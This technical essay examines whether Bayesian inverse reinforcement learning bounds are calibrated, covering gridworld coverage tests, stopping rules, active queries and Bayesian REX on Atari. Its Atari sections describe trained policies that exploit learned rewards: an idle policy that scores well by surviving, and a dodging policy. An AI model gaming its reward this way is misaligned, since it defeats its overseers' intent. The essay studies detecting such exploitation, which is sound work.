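*Markov Chain Monte Carlo Estimation of Quantiles* (2012) proves that an order statistic from a sufficiently well-behaved chain is still approximately normal around the true quantile, but its variance has to be estimated from how much the count of samples below the quantile varies between blocks of the chain. Thinning also helps, but the tester should compute the effective sample size for the losses. *Field-level inference in cosmology* (2025) defines that figure for one variable, and it needn't apply to another.

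Brown and Niekum ran 10,000 steps, dropped the first 100 and kept every 20th, which leaves 495 samples. If those were independent and the posterior exact, the bounds should hold at these rates:

| Quantile α | Loss reported, of 495 | Minimum rate at which the bound holds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 456th smallest | 91.9% |
| 0.95 | 478th smallest | 96.4% |
| 0.99 | 494th smallest | 99.6% |

At α = 0.99 the bound is the second-largest loss in the sample, so it depends on a couple of rewards.

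### The 2018 gridworld tests

Brown and Niekum compared their bound with one that needs no posterior. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, a policy's return is the weight vector times its expected feature counts $\mu(\pi)$, the discounted number of times each feature is active. Let $\hat\mu$ be the average counts in the demonstrations. The worst possible reward puts all its weight on the feature where the two differ most:

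$$\max_{\|w\|_1=1}w^\top\bigl(\hat\mu-\mu(\pi)\bigr)=\|\hat\mu-\mu(\pi)\|_\infty$$

The worst-case feature-count bound holds if the demonstrator is optimal and the counts are accurate. It is loose because the demonstrations may make the worst-case reward very unlikely.

The main test used 200 random 9×9 gridworlds, each with its own random feature weights. Each cell had one of eight features. Moves went in the intended direction 70% of the time and sideways otherwise. There were nine possible start states, and γ was 0.9. A simulated demonstrator followed the optimal policy for 100 steps per demonstration, and the learner assumed β = 100. The evaluated policy was optimal for the most probable reward. Brown and Niekum computed bounds at α = 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99, with δ = 0.05.

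They call all three bounds highly accurate, meaning the bounds were rarely below the true loss. The feature-count bound was never below it but was much looser than the posterior bounds, which tightened after a few demonstrations.

The clearest figures come from repeating this experiment with a policy from the Projection algorithm, an older method by Abbeel and Ng that matches the demonstrator's feature counts. The baseline was a theoretical bound by Syed and Schapire, which holds without any assumption about which rewards are likely. The table gives the average bound after one, five and nine demonstrations.

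| Bound | 1 | 5 | 9 | Share of trials in which it held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior, α = 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.98 |
| Posterior, α = 0.99 | 1.14 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 1.00 |
| Syed and Schapire | 142.59 | 63.77 | 47.53 | 1.00 |

No policy in these worlds can lose more than 10, since the rewards of two cells differ by at most 1 and γ is 0.9. The theoretical bound is therefore always true and says nothing. Brown and Niekum calculate that it would take 23,146 demonstrations to bring it down to the 0.94 that their method reaches with one. (The formula they print gives 102 for one demonstration and about 11,800 demonstrations to reach 0.94, which changes little.)

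The observed rate of 98% is compatible with the 96.4% expected from an exact posterior, because the standard error with 200 worlds is about 1.3 percentage points. The perfect score at α = 0.99 does not rule out a failure rate above the stated 1%. If the true rate were 1.5%, 200 trials would still produce no failures about 5% of the time.

The setting also favoured the method. The true weights came from the same uniform distribution that the learner used as its prior, and the demonstrator made no mistakes. When two actions are nearly tied, an optimal demonstrator is more consistent than the Boltzmann formula predicts with β = 100. For a gap of 0.01 in value, the formula gives the better action a probability of only 73%. The learner should therefore draw weaker conclusions than the demonstrations support, which probably makes the bounds more conservative.

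### Noisy demonstrators and the choice of β

In a second experiment, the demonstrator took a random action 20% of the time and the optimal action otherwise. Brown and Niekum computed the 0.95 bound with several values of β. The bound tightened as β rose, and at β = 50 it often fell below the true loss. With β above 1 and up to 10, the bound was highly accurate and still tighter than the feature-count bound.

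A large β does so much damage because it makes the demonstrator's mistakes extremely improbable under the model. This demonstrator picks each of the three wrong actions 5% of the time. If a wrong action is worth 0.2 less than the best, β = 50 makes it about 22,000 times less likely than the best, so the sampler moves towards rewards under which the wrong action was a good choice. With β = 5 the ratio is only 2.7, and the sampler can accommodate a few mistakes without changing the reward much.

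No value of β describes this demonstrator correctly, because under the Boltzmann model mistakes are rarer when they lose more return, and this demonstrator's mistakes aren't. Removing repeated state-action pairs from the demonstrations may have made the problem worse. Brown and Niekum did this because they found that the likelihood could be sensitive to pairs that occurred very often. If a noisy demonstrator goes left nine times from one cell and right once, the learner receives one of each. The demonstrator then appears to have no preference, and the learner loses most of the evidence that going right was a mistake.

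Changing the assumed β therefore takes the same algorithm, on the same kind of gridworld, from safe to unsafe. A small β is the cautious choice here, but it gives a looser bound. Without the true reward, a user can't tell from the bound alone whether it is safe, because an overconfident bound looks the same as a valid tight one.

### Policies that the learner didn't choose

Brown and Niekum also varied the policy under evaluation. They took the optimal policy for the true reward and switched it to a wrong action in 0, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 of the 81 cells. With one demonstration, all the posterior bounds except the one at α = 0.99 held less often as the policy got worse. With nine demonstrations, they held in more than 95% of worlds even for a policy that was wrong in over three quarters of the cells.

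The decline after one demonstration needn't mean that the posterior was wrong. The averaging argument covers policies that depend only on the demonstrations, but the experimenters used the true reward to build policies that were bad under it. Such a policy tends to lose less under other rewards in the posterior, so even an exact posterior would underestimate the loss too often. The guarantee also doesn't apply to a policy from elsewhere if its designer knew something about the person's reward that the demonstrations don't show.

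The result for zero wrong cells has the opposite problem. The true loss is then zero, no bound can be below it, and a perfect score is automatic. The same thing inflates any test in which the learned policy is often optimal. If it is optimal in 80% of worlds and the bound fails in a quarter of the others, the bound still holds 95% of the time overall. Testers should report the rate separately for worlds where the true loss is above zero, as a warning sign if not as a calibration test. (Restricting attention to those worlds selects on the true reward, so even exact bounds may fall short of α there.)

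### Ranking driving policies

The driving experiment tested whether the bound ranks policies correctly. A simulated car on a three-lane highway must steer around slower traffic and can also leave the road on either side. The learner saw one 100-step demonstration, in which the driver changed lanes at random while avoiding collisions and staying on the road. Brown and Niekum bounded the loss of three hand-built policies. The table gives averages over 20 repetitions.

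| Policy | Collisions | Posterior bound, α = 0.95 | Feature-count bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids cars, prefers the right lane | 0 | 0.85 | 5.51 |
| Stays on the road, ignores cars | 13.65 | 1.09 | 1.93 |
| Stays on the road, tries to hit cars | 42.75 | 2.44 | 4.11 |

The posterior bound ranks the drivers correctly, but the feature-count bound ranks the safe driver last. Lane features are active at every step and collisions are rare, so a driver who keeps to the right lane has very different feature counts from one who wanders across all three. The posterior also reflects the demonstrator's repeated choice of actions that avoided cars.

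This experiment has no ground-truth reward, so the 0.85 can't be checked. A ranking can also be right when every bound is too low by the same factor. The experiment is decent evidence that the posterior captured what mattered in the demonstration, but it doesn't show whether the bound is calibrated.

Brown and Niekum also use the bound to improve a policy. In a small gridworld, one demonstration shows that red cells are worse than white ones but not by how much. A search changes the action in one cell at a time and keeps whichever change lowers the 0.99 bound most. The resulting policy sensibly detours around the red cells, but the final bound needs fresh samples, as in the rank tests, because the search has tuned the policy to the old ones.

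### Stopping when the bound is low enough

A natural use of the bound is to decide when to stop collecting demonstrations. Trinh, Chen and Brown (2022), in *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn it into a rule: after each demonstration, recompute the policy and the bound, and stop once the bound is at or below a threshold ε. They express the loss as a share of what there is to gain over a policy $\pi_{\text{rand}}$ that acts at random:

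$$\frac{V^*_R-V^\pi_R}{V^*_R-V^{\pi_{\text{rand}}}_R}$$

A value of 0.1 means the policy loses a tenth of the gap between random and optimal behaviour. Rescaling the reward or adding a constant to it doesn't change this value, so the threshold can be interpreted without knowing the reward's units.

They first tested the bound alone in 5×5 gridworlds with four features, at α = 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99. The bound was at or above the true loss in almost all worlds, and it came close to zero within five or six demonstrations, each a single state and action. The tests of the full rule added a driving task, a lunar lander and a robot reaching task with a lava pit, all with α = 0.95 and thresholds from 0.1 to 0.5. The simulated demonstrator always acted optimally.

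The bound was compared with two other stopping rules. One stopped when the policy hadn't changed for several demonstrations, and the other stopped when the policy matched every action in a held-out set. Each rule was scored by F1, which is the number of correct stops divided by the sum of that number and half the number of errors. An error was either stopping too early or failing to stop when the policy was already good enough. In the gridworld and driving tasks, the bound scored near 1.00 at every threshold and needed at least 25% fewer demonstrations than the held-out rule. Waiting for a stable policy scored much lower, because a run of similar demonstrations leaves the policy unchanged whether or not it is good.

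F1 converts roughly to an error rate. If 5% of stops came too early and there were no other errors, F1 would be 0.974. A score of 0.99 or more means that at most 2% of stops were premature, well below the 5% that α = 0.95 allows. The bound is conservative in these tests, as expected with a faultless demonstrator.

Errors grew when Trinh and colleagues corrupted some of the demonstrations. The false positive rate stayed below 5% until around 20% of the demonstrations were suboptimal, and overall accuracy stayed above 95% until around 30% were. The share of stops that were wrong can be much higher than the false positive rate, which is usually calculated over all the checks at which the run should have continued. If 100 runs each include about ten such checks and ten of the runs stop too early, the false positive rate is about 1%, but a tenth of the robots go into service with a policy that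 misses the threshold. Trinh and colleagues also tried the rule with human demonstrators. Because people make mistakes, those trials test the demonstrator model as much as the bound.

Checking the bound after every demonstration raises a concern familiar from clinical trials, that with enough checks one will eventually pass by chance. Repeated checking does not affect α if the posterior is exact, because the posterior probability at the moment of stopping is correct whatever the demonstrations were, and is therefore correct on average over stopping times. It does weaken the $1-\delta$ confidence level. If the true quantile is just above ε for ten checks in a row, each with fresh samples, the chance that at least one bound falls below ε can reach 40%. With many samples, the bound falls only slightly below ε, which does little harm. An approximate posterior that is sometimes much too narrow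 is more dangerous, because the rule stops the first time this happens.

Trinh and colleagues also compare their rule with older theoretical guarantees, which would require 1.6 million demonstrations (Abbeel and Ng) or 3.7 million (Syed and Schapire) for a threshold of 0.1. The comparison is unfair because these counts follow from the published formulas only if one inserts the normalised threshold where the formulas expect a loss in reward units. If the optimal policy beats the random one by 5 units, a threshold of 0.1 corresponds to a loss of 0.5 units, and the counts drop to about 65,000 and 146,000. These are still far too many demonstrations to collect in practice, so the conclusion holds.

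A second version of the rule stops when the policy improves on an existing baseline by a chosen percentage. It needs a lower bound on the improvement, so it uses the $(1-\alpha)$-quantile, in the lower tail of the posterior. F1 scores were between 0.95 and 1.00 for required improvements of 20% to 60%. However, the rule divides the improvement by the baseline's return, which is often negative in tasks with penalties. If the baseline earns −10 and the new policy −5, the formula gives −50%, although the new policy is better. Dividing by the absolute value would fix the sign, but adding a constant to the reward would still change the percentage.

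Others have applied the idea to constraints, the rules an expert obeys while pursuing a known reward. In *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Subramanian, Liu and colleagues (2024) let the user set a confidence level and return a constraint meant to be at least as strict as the true one with that confidence. Their method also reports when there are too few demonstrations to reach that level. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that the method obtains the constraint by taking a quantile of a learned distribution, so its confidence level, too, is only as reliable as that distribution.

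### Choosing demonstrations to reach a guarantee

A learner should need fewer demonstrations if it can choose where each one starts. *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reuses the policy-loss bound to make this choice. The learner requests a demonstration in the state where the bound is highest. Trinh and colleagues found that such queries cut the share of states needed by about 13%, with no loss of accuracy.

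The state with the highest bound isn't always the best one to ask about. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two states. In the first, one action earns 2 and the other −2, and both lead to the second state, where one action earns 10 and the other −10. The learner doesn't know which action is better in either state. With γ = 0.9, the potential loss is larger from the first state because it includes the discounted loss from the second. But asking in the first state reduces the expected loss only from 10.5 to 9.5, while asking in the second reduces it to 1.

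Their own method targets a "probably approximately correct" policy, one whose loss is below ε with at least a chosen posterior probability. They write this probability as 1 − δ, which corresponds to α in Brown and Niekum's bound and is unrelated to sampling error. For each state and action, the method tracks whether the current policy's choice is at least as good, slightly worse or clearly worse. It then requests the demonstration expected to be most informative about these comparisons.

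Bajgar and colleagues prove that this must eventually succeed. As long as no policy meets the criterion, there is a state where the learner's choice could be either optimal or clearly bad. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator would act differently in the two cases, so watching them there yields at least a fixed minimum of information. The total to be learned is finite, which caps the expected number of demonstrations at

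$$\frac{4\ln 3\;|A|^3(|A|-1)^4\,|S|^2}{\delta\,\bigl(1-e^{-\beta(1-\gamma)\varepsilon}\bigr)^2}$$

for $|S|$ states and $|A|$ actions. For a 10×10 gridworld with five actions, β = 4, γ = 0.9 and ε = δ = 0.1, this comes to about nine trillion. Bajgar and colleagues don't claim that the bound is tight. It shows that learning can't stall, as it did with an earlier method that kept asking about a "jail" cell in which every action was equivalent.

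The theorem concerns how soon the learner can certify the policy using its own posterior. Whether that certificate is correct again depends on calibration, and the proof assumes that the posterior is exact and β is known. Bajgar and colleagues used Markov chains throughout, after trying AVRIL's variational method and finding its uncertainty estimates unreliable for choosing queries. Their finding is consistent with the collapsed variances in the coverage tests.

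In simulation, the method did far better than the formula suggests. On 10×10 gridworlds with two possible start states, a version that gives more weight to frequently visited states had met the criterion with ε = δ = 0.1 by step 50, and its true loss was zero by then. Each step was one state and action. The theorem covers the unweighted version, which performed less well than the weighted one and about as well as the risk-aware queries.

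The stated confidence was 90%, and an average loss of zero over 16 random worlds implies that no certificate was false at that point. This is encouraging, but 16 worlds are too few to confirm the 90%. If 10% of certificates were false, 19% of such experiments would still show no failures, and even with a true error rate of 17%, about one in twenty would show none. The test also drew its rewards from the learner's prior and its demonstrations from the learner's assumed model. At up to five minutes of sampling per step, a 50-step run takes about four hours on one processor thread, so a large machine could run a few hundred worlds, which would bring the standard error below two percentage points.

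## Do the bounds of Bayesian reward extrapolation hold?

Computing a bound on policy loss requires solving one planning problem per sampled reward, which is too slow for anything as large as a video game. Brown and colleagues avoid the planning by learning from preferences instead of actions. Their method, Bayesian reward extrapolation (Bayesian REX), gives a nominal 95% lower bound on the return of any policy. They tried it on five Atari games, where the bounds often ranked policies sensibly but sometimes failed badly. Sensible rankings don't show how often the bounds hold, and no published experiment has measured this.

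### From ranked recordings to a lower bound

The method starts from 12 recordings of mediocre play and all 66 pairwise preferences among them. It then works as follows:

1. Train a neural network that turns each game screen $s$ into 64 numbers, the features $\phi(s)$. Its training tasks include guessing the player's action from two successive screens, reconstructing the screen, and predicting which of two recordings ranks higher.
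2. Freeze the network and model the reward as a weighted sum of features, $R(s)=w^\top\phi(s)$, with $\|w\|_2=1$.
3. Add up the features over each recording $\tau_i$ to get a total $\Phi_i$.
4. Sample weight vectors from the posterior with a Markov chain, using the Bradley-Terry likelihood with β = 1 and $w^\top\Phi_i$ as the return of recording $\tau_i$.
5. Play the policy under evaluation 100 times and average its feature totals to get $\Phi_\pi$. Each sampled $w$ then predicts a return of $w^\top\Phi_\pi$.
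6. Sort the predicted returns and report the 5% quantile.

This is a value at risk in the lower tail, because low returns are the bad outcomes. Unlike the order-statistic bound on policy loss, it makes no allowance for sampling error. Each step of the chain needs only a few multiplications because the feature totals never change. A laptop produces 100,000 samples in about five minutes, whereas ordinary Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning would need more than ten hours on a graphics card to produce one sample.

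The speed depends on bounding return rather than policy loss. A user can't tell from a return bound of 31.5 whether the best policy would earn 35 or 3,500. To bound the loss, one would also need the best achievable return under every sampled reward. Finding these returns would take 11 years, at ten hours for each of the 9,750 samples that Brown and colleagues' settings keep. Using the best policy already at hand in place of the optimal one would be quick but would underestimate the loss. One could instead bound the difference in return between two policies, $w^\top(\Phi_\pi-\Phi_{\text{ref}})$, which requires no planning and shows whether a new policy probably beats a trusted one.

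### Four snapshots and a policy that does nothing

Brown and colleagues trained an agent on the real game score and saved it at four stages, from A (earliest) to D (latest). They also evaluated a policy that never acts. Learned rewards often give a small positive amount for every time step, so a policy can earn a high total learned reward just by surviving. The table gives the 95% lower bound for each policy, with its average game score in brackets.

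| Game | A | B | C | D | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 7.9 (481) | 11.9 (703) | 24.9 (1,829) | 31.5 (2,587) | −1,557.1 (0) |
| Breakout | 0.5 (1.9) | 3.7 (15.8) | 5.8 (27.7) | 6.2 (41.2) | 1.0 (0) |
| Enduro | 48.2 (7) | 52.0 (26) | 135.8 (145) | 192.9 (200) | −31.7 (0) |
| Seaquest | 10.8 (339) | 24.1 (827) | 25.4 (872) | 25.3 (888) | 842.5 (0) |
| Space Invaders | 20.6 (195) | 48.7 (436) | 63.6 (575) | 63.8 (598) | 3.8 (0) |

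Beam Rider is the method's best case. The idle policy survives for 99,994 steps, until the emulator times out, and its average predicted return is 102.5, compared with 57.6 for D, so anyone who looked only at the average would choose it. Per step, the average prediction is +0.001 and the 5% quantile is −0.016, so under the posterior an idle step could be slightly good or slightly bad. Over nearly 100,000 steps, that uncertainty adds up to a bound of −1,557 on the return.

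In Breakout, the idle policy never releases the ball. Brown and colleagues describe its bound of 1.0 as low, and it is low compared with the policy's average prediction of 41.2, but it is twice the bound of A, which does score points. The best policy, an agent trained on the most probable reward, scored 401 but had a bound of −370.2. Brown and colleagues suggest that this policy was too unlike the recordings, the best of which scored only 32 and contained no evidence about hitting the upper layers of bricks. Caution about unfamiliar behaviour is reasonable, but a user who rejected every policy with a bound below A's would reject the best policy and keep the idle one.

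The Seaquest result is worse. The idle policy's bound is 33 times D's, so the lower tail offers no protection at all.

Adding labels fixed both failures. In Breakout, Brown and colleagues added one recording of the 401-point policy, ranked best, and one of the idle policy, ranked worst. Their bounds became 289.1 and −13.5, respectively, and all six policies were in the right order. In Seaquest, adding a single 3,000-step recording of idling lowered that policy's bound to −578.2, although D's bound then fell below those of B and C. This is a sensible way to use the method when a person is watching, but that person must already suspect the policy that needs a label.

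### A step counter ranks the snapshots almost as well

The correct order of A to D is weaker evidence than it looks, because better players usually survive longer. Ranking the four snapshots by average game length gives the right order in Beam Rider, Breakout and Seaquest, and in Enduro apart from a tie between A and B. It fails only in Space Invaders, where C outlasts D. The posterior bound also ranks the snapshots correctly in four games, and in Seaquest it reverses C and D by 0.1. Brown and colleagues tested the idle policy because they had noticed the correlation with game length.

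Comparisons at equal length remove this shortcut. In one, Brown and colleagues cut three Beam Rider policies to their first 2,000 steps:

| Policy | Score | 95% lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the real score | 2,135 | 19.5 |
| Trained on the Bayesian REX reward | 649 | 38.1 |
| Dodges left and right between lines of fire | 2 | 10.2 |

The bound identifies the dodging policy, which had learned to exploit an earlier version of the reward. However, it overrates the policy trained on the current reward, whose bound is twice that of a player that scores more than three times as much. Training selected for behavior that gets high reward under this posterior, including behavior rewarded by mistake. An engineer would most want to check policies trained this way.

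### Human play

One of the researchers also played Beam Rider and Enduro in four styles each. All the recordings of a game have the same length.

| Game | Style of play | Score | 95% lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | Plays well | 1,092 | 5.8 |
| Beam Rider | Tries but plays badly | 396 | 4.5 |
| Beam Rider | Shoots but tries to miss | 176 | 2.4 |
| Beam Rider | Seeks enemy bullets, never shoots | 0 | 0.8 |
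| Enduro | Races well | 177 | −113.2 |
| Enduro | Alternately passes cars and drops back | 44 | −130.4 |
| Enduro | Stays beside the last car | 0 | −160.6 |
| Enduro | Rams other cars | 0 | −214.3 |

The bounds match the order of the scores in both games. They rank the player who tries to miss below the clumsy one, which is fairly impressive because both move and shoot. This is better evidence than the snapshots provide that the reward captures something about the game beyond survival. However, it comes from only eight recordings, all made by one member of the research team.

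The Enduro figures also look odd beside the earlier ones. Good human driving has a bound of −113.2, while doing nothing for almost the same number of steps has −31.7. If both figures come from the same posterior, the bound is higher for a car that crawls along the track than for one that scores 177. The gap could also arise because the figures come from different runs of the method.

Game length distorted the bounds again in Space Invaders, where the researcher played in eight styles. Hiding behind a barrier without shooting had a bound of 39.0, while shooting only two columns of aliens, which scored 315, had a bound of 25.9. When Brown and colleagues compared only the first 600 steps, the three styles that scored best over the full games had the three highest bounds.

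### The comparison with an ensemble and dropout

In an appendix, Brown and colleagues computed similar bounds with two simpler methods. The first was an ensemble of five reward networks, trained with different seeds and different excerpts from the same recordings. The second was dropout, which runs one network 50 times, each time with a random half of its last-layer weights switched off. The table counts successes from the published bounds.

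| Method | Games with A to D in the right order | Games with the idle policy below all four |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian REX | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Ensemble of five | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Dropout | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

No method is best at both ranking the snapshots and detecting the idle policy. Dropout ranks the snapshots perfectly, but its Seaquest bound is 10,478.5 for idling and only 214.2 for D. The ensemble detects the idle policy every time, but its Beam Rider bound for D (−304.0) is worse than its bound for A (−119.5). Brown and colleagues conclude that the ensemble's Beam Rider bounds represent risk less accurately than those of Bayesian REX. That is fair for the snapshots, but the ensemble did better on the idle policy, which was the test for reward hacking. Either difference could be luck, because there were only five games and one trained model per method in each.

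The three bounds also measure somewhat different things. Bayesian REX averages the 100 games before taking the quantile, so its spread comes only from uncertainty about the reward. The other two methods take the quantile over individual games as well, so their spread also includes luck during play. And because each of the five ensemble members supplies a fifth of the predictions, the 5% quantile usually falls among those of the member with the lowest predictions, and that one network largely determines the bound.

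### Ranking is not coverage

None of these tables shows whether a 95% bound holds 95% of the time. Checking this requires the policy's true return in the same units as the bound. Game scores are in points, while predicted returns are in units that depend on the network's features and the length of $w$, so D's Beam Rider bound of 31.5 can't be meaningfully compared with its score of 2,587. In an earlier workshop paper on the same method, *Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences*, Brown and Niekum (2019) acknowledge that the scale of the true reward is unknown and recommend using the results mainly to compare policies.

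A tester could convert the units, because the emulator reports points as they are scored. The tester would fit the weights that best reproduce those points from the 64 features, scale the weights to length one, and compute each policy's return under them. If no weights reproduced the points well, the tester would learn that the reward class is wrong.

Even then, there would be too few trials. Each game has one set of recordings and one posterior, which all its policies share, so if the posterior gives survival too much weight, it does so for every policy in that game. The study therefore contains about five independent trials. If the bounds held only 55% of the time, they would still hold in all five trials in about one in twenty such studies.

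The extra labels allow one partial check, because the features and the length of $w$ stay the same, so the units match. In Seaquest, the first posterior gave policy D a 95% probability of a return above 25.3. After one more recording, the average predicted return for D was 3.2. The averages for the other snapshots also fell to less than a sixth of their earlier lower bounds, and the idle policy went from a lower bound of 842.5 to an average of −321.7.

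A calibrated posterior can shift this much, but it should do so rarely. The first posterior gave a 5% probability that D's return was below 25.3. The updated probability, averaged over the labels that might come next, must also be 5%, so it can rise above one half at most 10% of the time. The test isn't quite fair, since the researchers chose the new recording because they knew the bound was wrong. The shift is still a warning sign, but it counts as one trial rather than five.

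### How β and the length of the weights determine the width

Bayesian REX fixes both β and the length of $w$ at 1. This gives the reward a scale, but it also determines how strongly each label narrows the posterior. The likelihood depends on β times the difference in feature totals, and the size of the features is a by-product of the network's training.

For example, suppose there are two features, and $w$ is equally likely to point in any direction. In the only labeled comparison, the preferred recording has $d$ more of the first feature than the other recording and the same amount of the second. The policy being evaluated collects one unit of the first feature and none of the second, so its return is between −1 and 1.

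| β × d | 95% lower bound on return |
|---|---|
| 0 (no information) | −0.99 |
| 1 | −0.96 |
| 10 | 0.02 |
| 100 | 0.08 |

Depending on β, the same label can leave the bound almost at its minimum or make it positive. Multiplying all the features by ten has the same effect as multiplying β by ten, even though the recordings and the labeller are unchanged. Once β is large, the bound stops changing, because the label then rules out half the directions. A large β does more harm when there are many labels and some are wrong, as it did to the policy-loss bounds in Brown and Niekum's 2018 gridworld tests.

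This danger did not arise on Atari, because the labels came from the game score and contained no errors. In Beam Rider, the average predicted returns of the good and bad human games differ by 1.7. With β = 1 and a reward equal to the posterior average, the model gives a labeller a 15% chance of preferring the bad game, but labels based on the game score would never favour it. The likelihood therefore treats the labels as weaker evidence than they are, which probably makes the bounds more conservative.

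Real people would make mistakes, and the mistakes would be correlated. If someone ranks 12 recordings and puts one of them four places too high, that one mistake makes four of the 66 pairwise labels wrong, but the likelihood treats them as four independent errors.

### Features, mixing and the prior

Brown and colleagues state that their bounds are safe only if the pre-trained features are good, the Markov chain mixes rapidly, and the preferences are accurate. The main experiments used perfect labels, which guaranteed accurate preferences, but the other two assumptions are open to doubt.

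The posterior covers uncertainty about the 64 weights but treats the features as known. The network learned those features partly from the same rankings that the Markov chain later uses as evidence, and using the labels twice tends to make a posterior overconfident. The workshop paper had trained its features on rankings alone, and its bounds ordered policies poorly in some games. In Enduro, for example, the policy with the highest score (570) had the lowest bound. Brown and Niekum suspected that the features had overfitted to the rankings, so the later version added the other training tasks.

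The changes didn't help in Breakout. The workshop version had given the idle policy a bound of −134.9, far below A's −1.7, and had given its best policy the highest bound. The later version reversed both results. It used different features, a different prior, longer chains and a different way of fixing the length of $w$, so the cause is unclear. But since the 95% bound can change sign with these choices, it depends on them as much as on the recordings.

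One of these changes, the new constraint on the weights, probably slowed the Markov chain. The workshop version made the absolute values of 65 weights add up to one, so a typical weight was about 0.015, and the chain's random steps of 0.005 were a third of that. In plots of three weights, the chain appeared to mix rapidly. The later version made the squares of 64 weights add up to one, which raised a typical weight to 0.125. It kept the step size of 0.005 in every game except Seaquest, so in those games each step was only 4% of a typical weight.

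This matters most for feature combinations that the labels barely constrain. If the chain accepted every proposal and the labels had no effect, successive weight vectors would have a correlation of about 0.9992. The 195,000 steps after the warm-up would then be equivalent to only about 77 independent samples, and the share of the posterior below the reported bound would have a standard error of 2.5 percentage points. A bound labelled 95% could easily be a 92.5% or a 97.5% bound, even if the model is correct. The chain covers a narrower posterior faster, but it also rejects more proposals. Reporting the effective sample size of the predicted returns would show how large this error is in practice.

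Brown and colleagues also made the prior exclude every reward that gives the lowest-ranked recording a negative return, so that reinforcement learning would work well on the learned reward. (Their printed formula tests whether an exponential is negative, which is impossible, but their text makes the rule clear.) They argue that the rule only shifts the range of returns. However, adding a constant to the reward changes the likelihood when recordings differ in length, and a weighted sum of fixed features may not be able to represent the shift. The rule favours rewards that give bad play a positive return, so it may help the idle policy.

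The Breakout repair also seems to conflict with this prior. Once the idle recording ranks last, its return cannot be negative under the rule, yet the idle policy's average predicted return is −5.0, and idle games of Breakout are all nearly identical. Brown and colleagues presumably dropped the rule for that run or kept applying it to the old recordings. The two sets of bounds may therefore differ in their priors as well as their data.

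### The experiment that would test coverage

Brown and colleagues came close to running it. To compare Bayesian REX with ordinary Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, they generated 100 random 6×6 gridworlds with four features and known rewards, using β = 50. They then measured the average policy loss of the policy each method learned:

| Data given to each method | Bayesian REX | Ordinary Bayesian method |
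|---|---|---|
| 2 recordings: ranked random play / optimal play | 1.779 | 0.044 |
| 10 recordings: ranked random play / optimal play | 0.019 | 0.020 |
| 30 recordings, ranked random play for both | 0.006 | 3.158 |
| 30 recordings, optimal play for both | 0.034 | 0.006 |

In the last row, Bayesian REX received artificial preferences for the optimal recordings over random ones. The results show that ten rankings of random play can be as useful as ten optimal demonstrations. They don't test the bounds, because Brown and colleagues used only the average reward from each posterior. They had the true weights and the posterior samples, so with very little extra work they could have counted how often the bounds held.

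A full test would go as follows:

1. Draw true weights $w^*$ uniformly from all vectors of length one.
2. Generate 12 recordings and label every pair at random with the Bradley-Terry probabilities under $w^*$.
3. Run the Markov chain and compute the 5% quantile of $w^\top\Phi_\pi$, both for a policy fixed in advance and for the policy that is optimal under the average reward.
4. Record a hit if $w^{*\top}\Phi_\pi$ is at or above the bound.
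5. Repeat in 475 worlds, enough for a standard error of one percentage point.

As long as the simulation matches the learner's prior and likelihood, this tests only the Markov chain. The tester can then break one assumption at a time, for example by labelling with β = 0.2 while the learner assumes β = 1, by moving whole recordings up or down the ranking, or by hiding a feature. The rule about the lowest-ranked recording should be tested in a separate run, because when rewards are as likely to be negative as positive, the worst of 12 recordings will usually have a negative return, and the prior then excludes the true reward. For each run, the tester should also report how far the bounds lie below the true returns.

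The same test could use the Atari features without playing more games. The tester would draw a random $w^*$, use it to relabel the 12 existing recordings, and check the bounds for policies whose feature totals are already known. At five minutes per chain, 475 trials would take about 40 hours on a laptop. This would test the chain in all 64 dimensions and with the unequal recordings that caused trouble in practice, but it wouldn't show whether the features capture the real score.

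### Later work

A search for later studies found no such test of Bayesian REX. The study with the most similar design is by Trinh and colleagues, who counted how often a bound on policy loss held in repeated gridworlds. Their learner saw optimal actions and solved the planning problems, so their good results don't carry over to Bayesian REX's preference likelihood or learned features.

*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) does use preferences and neural networks. It tracks a Gaussian posterior over a small subspace of a reward network's parameters and updates it after every answer. On simulated control tasks, the method was calibrated at least as well as four other Bayesian methods. However, calibration was measured on predicted preferences between pairs of recordings. A model could be right about those and still be wrong about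 a policy that behaves unlike any recording, such as one that idles for 100,000 steps.

In September 2026, *The Missing Coefficients* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured the coverage of intervals for preference-based weights. The paper infers how much a user values each of 16 to 29 qualities of a generated text from the user's choices between pairs of outputs. Its model avoids two of the problems above. It infers the reliability of the choices instead of fixing it, and it rescales each pair's differences so that the largest is one, which stops the scale of the scores from affecting the width of the intervals. In simulations, 90% intervals for the weights, scaled by the inferred reliability, contained the true values 88.9% of the time after 10 choices and 89.2% after 25.

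These figures are close to nominal, but the simulated users followed the model's own prior and likelihood, so the test checks only whether the posterior was computed correctly. Ten yes-or-no answers reveal little about 16 or more weights, so many of the intervals were probably still close to the prior, as in the gridworld test of QVIRL. The test also covered only individual weights, not the return of a policy.

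## Calibration of reward ensembles

Developers of language models often train a reward model on people's choices between pairs of responses, then use reinforcement learning to make the language model produce responses that score highly. Researchers call ensembles of such reward models "calibrated" in three senses, and each needs its own test. Two concern the ensemble's spread, meaning the disagreement among its members.

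| Claim | Test | What the tester needs |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted preference probabilities match label frequencies | Compare predictions with held-out choices | More labels |
| Spread matches the error in the reward | Compare spread with the distance from the true reward | A known reward |
| Spread still warns of error after training against the ensemble | Repeat that comparison on the trained model's responses | A known reward and a training run |

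### Preference probabilities against labels

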